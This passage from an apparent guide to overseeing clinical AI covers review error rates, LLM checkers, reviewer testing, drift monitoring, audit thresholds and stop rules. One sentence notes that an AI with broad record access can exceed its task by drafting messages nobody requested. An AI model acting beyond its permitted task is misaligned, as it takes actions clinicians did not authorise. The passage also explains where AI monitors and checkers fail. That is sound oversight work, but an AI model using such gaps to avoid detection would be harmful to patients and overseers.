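Three quantities determine the residual error rate. Let *e* be the share of the AI's drafts that contain a serious error, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of sound drafts that reviewers spoil by introducing a serious error. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of the bad drafts, and the sound drafts make up a share 1 − *e* of the total. So:

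> Residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose that in the urgent-care service *e* is 2%, *d* is 70% and *f* is 0.5%. The AI produces 20 bad drafts a day, and reviewers miss six of them. Reviewers also introduce serious errors into about five of the 980 sound drafts. About 11 patients a day therefore receive advice with a serious error, and nearly half of those errors come from reviewers.

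Review still helps here, because without it there would be 20 errors. But as in the earlier example of a better AI, review adds more errors than it removes once *e* falls below *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 0.7% for these reviewers. When *e* is 0.5%, they correct 3.5 errors a day and introduce five.

A service can also use the formula to choose what to improve. Raising *d* from 70% to 90% would cut the daily total from 11 errors to seven. Lowering *f* from 0.5% to 0.1% would have the same effect and may be easier.

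Published estimates of *d* vary widely. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which means it caught about 88% of them. But reviewers can see a wrong word on the page. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. With *d* at 30%, review would reduce the urgent-care service's errors only from 20 a day to 19.

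Counting all serious errors equally leaves out how much harm each one does. Suppose that one in ten of the errors that reviewers correct would have killed or disabled someone, compared with one in 100 of those they introduce. Even at an *e* of 0.5%, review would then prevent about one such outcome every three days and cause one every 20 days, so it would be well worth having. If the proportions were reversed, the service should stop the reviews. A service should calculate the rate separately for the worst errors, as well as for each patient group. The formula also leaves out needless emergency visits and harm caused by waiting.

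### The cost of reviewing everything

At four minutes a case, 1,000 reviews take 67 hours. A clinician who spends six hours of her shift reviewing can get through 90 cases, so the service needs 12 reviewers a day. The service allows five minutes per consultation in all, which leaves one minute for anything else the case requires. Four minutes is tight, since a 1,000-word conversation takes about that long to read, and in simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

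Patients also arrive unevenly. If 100 come in one evening hour and four reviewers are on duty, 60 will have an answer by the end of the hour and 40 will still be waiting. Reviewing the most urgent cases first is sensible, but if the AI judges urgency, the patients whose emergencies it has missed will wait longest. The woman with the burning pain would be near the back, behind people the AI had correctly rated as more urgent than reflux.

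Reviewing only flagged cases would save most of this time. Suppose the flag picks out 150 cases a day, including 12 of the 20 bad drafts. With the same reviewers, about 12 errors a day would remain, compared with 11 if they reviewed everything. Reviewing the other 850 cases takes 57 hours and makes little difference, because reviewers correct between five and six errors there but introduce about four. This result depends on how many bad drafts the flag catches. If it caught only six of the 20, between 16 and 17 errors would remain.

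It would also mean that 850 patients a day received advice no clinician had seen. The service would have moved most of its patients to a higher level of AI independence, which requires stronger evidence.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians choose cases for review by how the AI tends to fail, instead of reviewing a fixed share. Triggers that flag a case include unsupported citations, answers that change when the AI runs again, agreement with a patient's unsafe assumption, and rare or urgent conditions. Clinicians also need to review a random sample of unflagged cases to find the errors these triggers miss. If they checked 50 unflagged cases a day, they would find about ten serious errors a month, enough to start improving the triggers.

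### A second AI as a checker

A second AI can read every case in seconds without fatigue. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested automated checking by planting faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote among LLMs caught 87% of the faults, a checker based on fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

The LLMs and the rules together missed 3% of the faults. If they had failed independently, they would have missed about 4% (13% × 29%), so their weaknesses were largely different. The benchmark's own grading method caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. A high overall detection rate can therefore hide a complete failure on one type of error.

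Omissions are the hardest type of error for LLMs to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that LLMs checking clinical notes were poor at noticing what was missing. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including different instructions and more votes, made the checker usable on single notes. In the NOHARM tests, more than 80% of severe errors in AI advice were omissions, so a second LLM is likely to be weakest where the urgent-care service most needs help. The fixed rule in the hazard list that searches for pain on effort would be more dependable for that one hazard.

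LLMs may also focus on the wrong things. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a system that checks drafts against information from the local clinic and a list of error types. Its developers suggest that human reviewers may notice more clinical nuances than LLMs, which may be better at detecting differences in style.

A second checker, human or machine, helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap in errors before launch by having clinicians and the AI assess the same cases separately. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. A hospital that assumed independence would overestimate how many errors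 the second check catches.

The measurement is useful, but the suggested pass mark is hard to apply. A hospital would have to show that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the pair's errors were independent. At the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The urgent-care service sees 20,000 patients in 20 days, but experts taking ten minutes per case would need over 3,300 hours to judge that many cases.

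### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. In *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this oversight moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients. In their view, it relies on the fragile assumption that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can also detect the errors of a complex system.

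In the article's example, the AI flags a cyst on a thyroid scan as probable cancer, but the specialist sees a harmless cyst. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right, so it is easier for her to agree. A reviewer at the urgent-care service would face the same pressure when the AI sent someone to hospital needlessly.

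An experiment published in November supports the doubt about whether people overseeing an AI will detect its malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

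Half the participants gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, but this did not protect them from its errors. Their unaided answers stayed about as good throughout, but they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the last ten cases, where the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, while those who heard the AI first got 65%. Recording a first answer is still useful for measuring reliance, but the urgent-care service can't assume it is a safeguard. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, so experienced reviewers might do better with an obvious fault. However, real malfunctions are rarely so extreme, and a subtle one could be harder to notice.

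According to Medical Protection (2025), which provides indemnity to doctors, the usual reason for keeping a clinician in the loop is that people bring professional judgment. Parsons and Rodman go further, arguing in an article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because an AI can't accept a risk or own the outcome. This is a good reason for a clinician to decide with the patient whether a treatment is worth its risks, but a weaker one for her to approve 90 drafts a shift.

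*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call current oversight "symbolic reassurance". They want organisations that design and deploy AI to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* recommends fitting review better into clinical work, or letting clinicians rely on proven AI. Its example is Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself while people audit a sample. Hardian is a consultancy with Oxipit as a client, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The example is also an easier case than urgent care, because the AI handles one kind of image and leaves the abnormal ones to radiologists.

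*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who use it. But the formula shows that a clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still make its advice safer if she corrects more harm than she introduces.

Toro-Tobon is right that a clinician's presence is not evidence of safety. Each service can measure *d* and *f* to find out whether her review protects patients, and sometimes it will. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer with measurements. A reviewer who approves 90 cases a shift at the rates above will miss a serious error about every second shift. Over 200 shifts a year, she will sign off more than 100 serious errors, even though she catches 70%. Most may do no harm, but it seems unfair to treat each one as her personal failure when the service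 chose the AI, the workload and the time limit.

### Testing the reviewers

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A service can test whether its reviewers have these four things.

The most direct test of reviewers is to put drafts with known errors into their normal queue and count how many of the errors they catch. Past consultations are the safest source of these drafts, because no patient is waiting for the result. The seeded errors should resemble those the AI makes, including omissions and questions it never asked. Seeding only wrong doses would overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

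If the urgent-care service seeded ten cases a day, reviewers would spend an extra 40 minutes a day on them. After 30 days, the service would have 300 results. If reviewers caught 210, *d* would be 70%, with a confidence interval from about 65% to 75%. Each of 30 clinicians would have seen only ten cases, again too few to rank individuals.

The service should tell reviewers that it seeds errors, but not which cases contain them. Seeding will probably make reviewers more alert, since AHRQ warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. This helps while seeding continues, but *d* may fall if it stops. The service should not punish reviewers for misses, because they would protect themselves by changing more drafts, which would raise *f*.

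Measuring *f* takes more work because spoiled drafts are rare. Experts have to examine sound drafts after review to see what the reviewers changed. If reviewers spoiled five of 1,000, the estimate is 0.5%, with a confidence interval from 0.16% to 1.2%. From this uncertainty alone, the number of errors reaching patients could range from about eight to 17 a day.

Double review, in which a second clinician independently checks the same draft, can be used to estimate how many real errors both reviewers miss. Suppose the first and second reviewers each find 14 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, and ten of these are the same. The second reviewers then caught ten of the first reviewers' 14 errors, or 71%. If they caught the same share of all errors, there were about 20 in total. The two groups found 18 between them, so both missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are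 hard for one clinician to spot are often hard for another.

To set its workload limit, the service could randomly assign reviewers to handle 15 or 20 cases an hour and compare how many seeded errors they catch. If the faster pace lowered *d* from 70% to 50%, it would save 17 hours of work a day but leave four more serious errors undetected. Managers could then decide openly whether to accept that trade-off. Managers also need a rule for busy evenings, such as calling in another clinician when the queue reaches 30 minutes, or reviewers will speed up without anyone deciding they should.

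Finally, reviewers need to be able to stop the AI. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that people who oversee high-risk systems must have the authority and the technical means to deactivate them. The urgent-care service could test this in a drill by having a reviewer report a fictitious fault and timing how long the duty doctor takes to switch the AI off. About 42 patients an hour use the service on average, so a three-hour delay in a real fault would expose around 125 patients to it.

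The drill should include a fault that each reviewer would encounter too rarely to recognise as a pattern. If a software update made the AI omit a warning for 12 patients a day, each of the 12 reviewers on duty would get about one of these cases and either correct the omission or miss it. Reviewers should therefore report every serious correction to the same person, who has the authority to stop the AI.

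## Monitoring after launch and deciding when to stop

Reviewers can report only the errors they notice, so the urgent-care service has to look for the others itself. It also has to keep looking because of drift, which is a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, records, practice or the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it. If the service tested the AI in summer, it won't see how the AI performs in flu season until months later. A new contract with an employer might also bring in hundreds of older patients.

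A model can drift while its average accuracy looks stable. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but its risk estimates had become less accurate. Such a model might estimate some patients' risk at 10% when their true risk had risen to 20%. A hospital that acts only on estimates above 15% would then miss these patients, even though the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, had barely changed.

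### What to watch

The developer and the organisation using the AI can divide this work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) gives developers the job of tracking drift and system stability, and gives the organisation the job of checking that the AI is safe in its own clinical work. It adds that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves. The urgent-care service might use this schedule:

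| What to watch | How often | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages and complaints; blank fields in records | Daily | A new group of patients, or a broken link to the records |
| The share of drafts at each level of urgency | Daily | The model or its instructions have changed |
| Serious errors after review | Daily audit; by patient group each month | The AI or the reviewers have got worse |
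| Overrides and time per review | Weekly | The AI has improved, or clinicians have stopped reading |
| Seeded errors that reviewers catch | Monthly | Reviewers are less alert |
| Clinicians' accuracy without the AI | Every three months | Clinicians are losing skills |
| Return visits, emergency visits, admissions | Monthly | Missed illness, or a bad flu season |
| Complaints | As they arrive | A problem that nobody thought to measure |

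Checks on inputs are easy to run because they need no expert judgment. If a service sees 1,000 patients a day and 15% are usually over 65, it expects about 150 of them, give or take 11, and would notice a jump to 250 on the first day. The change might be harmless, though, and the AI can get worse while its inputs look the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for changes in performance, designed to need few cases judged by experts.

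Measures of clinicians' behaviour should be interpreted together. When overrides fall from 10% to 5%, the AI has probably improved if reviewers still catch as many seeded errors as before. If reviewers catch fewer, they have probably become less careful. Very short reviews, however, are a warning by themselves. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centres, says that a clinician who signs an AI-written note in under a minute has almost certainly not reviewed it.

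Monitoring the system and deciding when to stop it both depend on good records. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical AI that links its output to what happened next in the patient's care. Researchers in a San Diego deployment used these records to test whether error patterns differed between groups of patients. The urgent-care service should store the model version, the conversation, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final advice for every case.

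### Why patient outcomes are a slow guide

Patient outcomes matter most, but the service learns about them late. To count emergency visits within a week, it has to wait out the week and then wait for hospitals or insurers to report the visits. A missed cancer may take a year to appear.

Outcomes also have many causes besides the AI. Suppose 3% of patients go to an emergency department within a week of their consultation, or about 900 a month. Suppose also that one in ten of the serious errors that get past review leads to such a visit. At 11 of these errors a day, that is 33 visits a month. If the error rate doubled, the total would rise from 900 to 933, which is about as much as it ordinarily varies between months. The service should still record these visits, because each one is worth examining, but it can't rely on the total to detect a rise in errors.

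A predictive model can also look less accurate when it helps doctors prevent the outcome it predicts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 high-risk patients, 50 would have a heart attack without treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 30 of the 40 heart attacks.

| | If nobody acts on the warnings | If doctors treat flagged patients |
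|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Heart attacks among the others | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Warnings that seem correct | 40% | 10% |

The model is as accurate as before, but its record now looks poor. If engineers retrained it on these outcomes, it would learn that the warning signs were less dangerous than they are. El Arab and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues that demonstrated this effect, and showed that monitoring which allows for it can prevent harmful retraining. (The sepsis alerts that Wong and colleagues studied could cause the opposite error.)

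The urgent-care service can reduce the problem by using evidence from before treatment, such as the heart tracing taken on the evening of the consultation. It can also have experts judge whether the advice was right given what was known at the time, which doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

### Auditing 50 cases a day

The service starts with the residual error rate of 1.1% from the earlier example, so 11 patients a day receive advice with a serious error. Each day, experts judge the advice in 50 of the service's 1,000 finished cases, chosen at random. At ten minutes a case, this takes just over eight hours.

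The number of errors in the sample will vary by chance, so the service needs a threshold above which it investigates. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the expected count. For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count. In 30 days, experts judge 1,500 cases, and the expected number of errors is 16.5. The square root of 16.5 is about 4.1, so the threshold is 16.5 + 3 × 4.1, or about 29.

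| | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cases audited | 350 | 1,500 |
| Expected errors at 1.1% | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| Errors that trigger an alarm | 10 | 29 |
| Expected errors if the rate doubles | 7.7 | 33 |
| Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles | 25% | 78% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.6% | 0.3% |

So the service would notice a doubling about four times in five after a month, but only about one time in four after a week. During that month, about 330 more patients would have received seriously wrong advice because of the doubling.

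A line at 29 is probably too high. Lowering it to 24 would raise the chance of noticing a doubling within the month to 96%, but would also cause a false alarm about once every 20 months. Investigating a false alarm takes a few days, which seems minor compared with missing a doubling.

The baseline also has to be reliable. A baseline of 11 errors in 1,000 cases has a confidence interval of about 0.55% to 2%. If the true rate had been 1.5% all along, a line at 24 would set off a false alarm in about 40% of months.

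#### Noticing sooner

A service that counts errors monthly may not notice a problem that starts on the second of the month until the month ends. A cumulative chart keeps a running score. In one version, the service adds a point for each serious error and subtracts a point after every 63 audited cases, without letting the score fall below zero. It investigates when the score reaches seven.

Sixty-three cases contain about 0.7 errors on average at the normal rate and 1.4 at double the rate. The score therefore tends to return to zero when the error rate is normal and to climb when it has doubled. This rule gives a false alarm about once every 21 months, which is similar to a monthly line at 24, but it detects a doubling after 18 days on average.

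Targeted sampling can shorten the delay further. Suppose a flag picks out 150 cases a day that contain 60% of the remaining errors. The error rate among these cases is 4.4%, so auditing 50 of them a day would be expected to find 15.4 errors in a week instead of 3.9. With the line again at three standard deviations, the service would have a 72% chance of noticing within a week if the error rate in the flagged cases doubled. But if it audited only these cases, it would learn nothing about the other 850 patients a day, so some audits should still come from the whole population.

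Hospitals can use disagreement between models to help choose cases for review. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that compares a commercial AI for detecting brain bleeds with five independently trained models. When they disagree, the case is more doubtful. A hospital can do this without access to the commercial product's internals. According to the brief, most radiology monitoring still means looking back at small, hand-labelled samples. However, all six models may agree on a wrong answer, for instance because the image is poor, so agreement can't replace the random audit.

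Small groups of patients need extra audits too. If 10% of patients type in a second language, 50 random audits a day include about five of them. If the error rate doubled in this group alone, the same kind of line would give the service only about a 12% chance of noticing within a month. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes registries that combine data from many health systems to flag such trends.

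### When the model changes

LLM suppliers often release new versions, and an unannounced change could invalidate months of testing. Version pinning means the service keeps using one named version until it decides to switch. Even with a pinned version, the instructions to the LLM, the medical sources it looks up and the software that supplies the patient's records can change. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends both version control and periodic revalidation, particularly for models that draw on outside sources.

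Before switching to a new version, the service should run it on a fixed test set, for example 1,000 cases with agreed answers, and compare the results with the old version's case by case. Suppose both versions make a serious error in 20 of the 1,000 drafts, but the new version has corrected 12 of the old errors and made 12 new ones, eight of which involve blood thinners. Comparing only the overall error rates would miss this new hazard, which reviewers have not learned to expect.

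LLMs can also give different answers to the same case, so the service should run the old version twice for comparison. If ten results change between those two runs, some of the 24 changes are probably random variation.

A fixed test set goes out of date as drugs, guidelines and patients change. The service should keep a core of unchanged cases for comparison and add new ones, especially cases from recent incidents. It shouldn't give the cases to the supplier, who might adjust the model until it passed them.

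If the new version passes, it can draft plans silently alongside the old one. If the two disagree about urgency or treatment in 5% of 1,000 daily consultations, for example, experts will have 50 cases a day to examine, all relevant to the decision. The service can then use the new version for a small share of patients, because running it silently doesn't test the questions it asks patients. The service should also seed errors again, since reviewers may check a better AI less carefully.

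Sometimes the service can't keep the old version. The supplier may retire it, or its replies may become too slow, which is why Google switched models halfway through AMIE's clinic study in Boston. With 90 days' notice, the service could spend two weeks on the fixed test set, 30 days running the new version silently and 30 days using it with a small share of patients, leaving about two weeks to deal with any problems. The service's contract should therefore guarantee a notice period and access to the old version during testing, whatever regulators require for updates. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the service needs another tested AI or enough clinicians to work without one.

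Suppliers also recall faulty products. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a study of 950 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. One named person at the service should receive recall notices and know which patients each product has affected.

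### Incidents and withdrawal

Suppose the woman with the burning pain receives the reflux advice and has a heart attack two days later. The service should tell her what happened, preserve the case record and decide the same day whether other patients are in danger.

A root-cause review then works backwards from the harm. It might find that an update two weeks earlier had shortened the AI's summaries, so they no longer mentioned the stairs. The clinician did not open the full conversation because 40 patients were waiting. The check for pain on effort should have blocked her approval, but it searched for "exercise" and "exertion" but not "climbing the stairs". Retraining the clinician would fix none of these problems.

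The review also has to find other patients with the same problem. The service has handled about 14,000 consultations since the update. If one in 200 mentions symptoms that come on with effort, clinicians need to reread about 70 conversations and call the patients who received the wrong advice. They can do this in a day, but only if the service kept the conversations and the version numbers.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes that hospitals decide in advance who is responsible for investigating incidents, telling patients and providing redress.

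Hospitals should choose their responses in advance too. *Clinical Domain* recommends setting limits for performance before launch and deciding what will follow if the AI crosses them, such as recalibration, suspension, a demand that the supplier act, or permanent retirement. For the urgent-care service, the rules might be:

| What happens | Response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
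| A death or disabling injury to which the AI may have contributed | Clinicians take over that type of complaint the same day | The service has found the cause, and the repair passes the fixed test set |
| The cumulative score reaches seven | Experts look for a common cause within two days, and the service restricts the AI where they find one | New audits are consistent with the baseline |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of seeded errors | Each reviewer handles fewer cases an hour | The rate is back to 70% |
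| The AI receives the wrong patient's records | The duty doctor switches it off for everyone | Engineers have repaired and tested the link |

Most of these responses are narrower than switching the AI off. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) likewise describes withholding particular actions, reducing the AI's independence or suspending it when the conditions for safe use no longer hold.

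Narrow restrictions are useful because stopping the AI can also harm patients. Without the AI, about 585 of the service's 1,000 daily patients must wait or go elsewhere. Stopping it completely is justified if it is mixing up records, but may do more harm than good if its error rate has risen from 1.1% to 2.2%. If clinicians take back only chest and upper abdominal pain, about 10% of consultations, the service needs roughly 12 more clinician-hours a day, which it could probably find by calling in two more clinicians.

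Automated systems also need a fallback for failures that no one has noticed yet. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that such failures can spread quickly and silently, and recommends a documented response for each one. For example, if the medicines list fails to load, the urgent-care app could send the patient to a clinician instead of letting the AI assume she takes no medicines.

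### What hospitals do now

Reports of AI projects contain little about oversight after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight afterwards. A hospital can monitor an AI without describing the monitoring in a research paper, so Yesil goes too far in concluding that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Still, the lack of reporting leaves other hospitals with few published examples to copy.

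Most US hospitals say that they do some monitoring. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic records. The hospitals that used it answered as follows:

| | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Checked for bias | 74% | 57% |
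| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

About four in ten of these hospitals therefore did not report monitoring most of their models, and 18% did not know whether they monitored any. These figures may be too favourable, because only 51% of hospitals replied to the survey and they described their own work. The survey covered models that classify patients or score their risk, which are easier to check than an LLM that writes advice.

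For the previous year, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated their accuracy and 44% evaluated bias, while ONC reports 80% and 73%. The two sources probably define evaluation differently, since ONC's figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models were 63% and 44%.

Hospitals can't assume that someone else has tested how an AI tool affects patients or will monitor it after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a post-launch surveillance plan. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the 1,357 devices.

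El Arab and colleagues screened 628 papers and found 18 relevant studies, only a few of which monitored an AI in live use. In one of these, a radiology AI's false alarms varied with the make of scanner, and the researchers found a probable case of automation bias. In another, monitoring led staff to change how they routed images to the AI and to replace a model. A third tracked a model's accuracy and the rates of positive and contaminated samples during silent running. The model's performance stayed stable while clinical conditions changed. None of the 18 was a trial comparing care with and without monitoring, so the argument for monitoring relies on reasoning and examples like these, and its benefit to patients remains unproven.

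### Keeping clinicians' skills

Returning to manual care also requires clinicians who can still work without AI. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight adenomas. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

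The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop. It also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, though the result is the same for patients examined without the AI. A doctor used to a highlighted screen might search less carefully on days without one, and recover within weeks if the AI were removed.

We don't yet know whether something similar happens to clinicians who review an LLM's drafts, but it is reasonable to worry. In the urgent-care service, the AI takes every history, so a clinician could go a year without deciding what to ask a patient with chest pain.

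Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The urgent-care service already collects some data on these skills, because clinicians record a first answer before seeing the draft in a random 2% of consultations. If experts judged all 600 of these answers each month, and accuracy fell from 85% to 79% between two months, the service would have nearly a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the drop from random variation. These answers test diagnosis but not history-taking, because the AI has already asked the questions.

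Clinicians have to take histories themselves to keep the skill. The service could assign a random 10% of patients to clinicians who work entirely without the AI. That would take about 12 clinician-hours a day and give each of its 30 clinicians around 100 such consultations a month. These patients would also be a permanent comparison group. If serious errors rose equally in both groups, something affecting both, such as a hard winter, would be a more likely cause than the AI.

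## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation and under the law

Audits, drills and stopping rules need people whose job it is to run them. The urgent-care service could assign the main decisions like this:

| Job | Who does it | What that person may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an AI for a stated use | The medical director, advised by a committee | Refuse or limit the use |
| Own it clinically | A doctor who reviews its drafts every week | Change what reviewers must check |
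| Watch the data | An analyst who reports to the medical director | Open an investigation |
| Switch it off | The duty doctor | Stop it for some patients or for all |
| Switch it back on | The medical director and the clinical owner | Nothing, since both must agree |
| Deal with the supplier | The operations manager | Refuse an update |

The analyst should not report to a manager whose budget depends on the time the AI saves. Restarting the AI requires two people because a growing queue will put pressure on whoever decides.

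*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends deciding before launch when the AI pauses automatically, who may pause and resume it, what staff do while it is paused, and how often they test the pause switch. Rehearsals can show, for example, that the fallback depends on someone who does not work nights or weekends.

### One request at a hospital

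Duke University's health system has published its process for approving algorithms (Bedoya et al., 2022, *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*). The process has four phases: development, silent evaluation, a test of effectiveness in care, and general use. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next phase.

Suppose the heart clinic at a hospital with a similar process asks for an AI to sort patients' messages by urgency and draft replies. The cardiologist who makes the request becomes the AI's clinical owner. She writes down its intended use and how long urgent messages wait now. The committee first asks whether the clinic needs an AI at all. If messages wait because nobody reads them on Saturdays, changing the rota would be cheaper.

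The committee then considers each function separately. In the handbook chapter's scheme, a clinician must approve every drafted reply and every change to a medication list, but human review is optional when an AI only routes a message to a queue. That seems too lenient for a heart clinic, where a message about chest pain could sit in the routine queue until Monday. (The chapter does tell hospitals to adapt the scheme to their own patients.)

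The AI needs permission to read messages and perhaps the list of diagnoses, but not to change anything in the record. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, many suppliers request broad access because it simplifies installation. An AI with broad access can exceed its task, for instance by deciding that a test result needs follow-up and drafting a message nobody requested.

During six weeks of silent running, the AI sorts 3,000 messages while nurses sort them as usual. Specialists later judge that 30 of the messages were urgent. The AI had marked 27 of these as urgent, or 90%, with a confidence interval from about 73% to 98%, so the committee will not let it replace the nurses. The committee could still approve a narrower use in which the AI may move a message up the queue but never down. The clinic would then test whether patients with urgent problems get an answer sooner. If they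 do, the committee approves general use for a year, and the approval lapses if the cardiologist leaves and nobody takes over as owner.

### Smaller organisations

A practice with four doctors can't staff a committee, but it can separate the main roles. One doctor is responsible for the AI, and another, who did not choose it, decides whether to approve it. The practice manager keeps a list of every AI tool in use, with its version, its permitted tasks and the person who can switch it off.

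Local testing is harder to scale down. If the doctors judge 60 drafts from past cases and find no serious error, then by the rule of three, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. A test this small would expose a badly faulty tool but not show that a good one is safe. The practice should therefore keep having clinicians approve every case, or pool its results with other practices that use the same version of the tool.

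A telemedicine firm may have enough staff but still have a conflict of interest, because the same few executives are responsible for both growth and safety. It could appoint an outside clinician to the committee and require her agreement before giving the AI more independence.

### What to get from the supplier

The AMA wants clinical AI tools to come with safety and efficacy data and with explanations physicians can use. The data matter more than the explanations here, because explaining an AI's predictions has not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong ones. The urgent-care service should ask for error counts by patient group, known failures, and serious incidents at other customers. It also needs the supplier's logs for its own patients, in a form it can keep if the contract ends.

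*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from NSO, a company that insures nurses, advises buyers to bargain for indemnification, help with monitoring, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply. Indemnification is a promise to cover another party's losses, for example if a patient sues. Buyers also need the developer to be insured, because a small start-up's promise is worth little without insurance.

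A disclaimer in a software licence can decide a liability case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The presentation also suggests rating each tool's legal risk by the likelihood of an error, the chance that someone will catch it, the harm it could do, and how easily a patient could win compensation. The first three factors are also useful for safety. The fourth includes how attractive the patient's case would be to a lawyer, so an organisation that used it to set safeguards would give less protection to patients who were unlikely to sue.

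### Rules in the United States

#### When software counts as a device

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016, if it meets four conditions. In simplified form, as set out in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors
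2. display or analyse medical information
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
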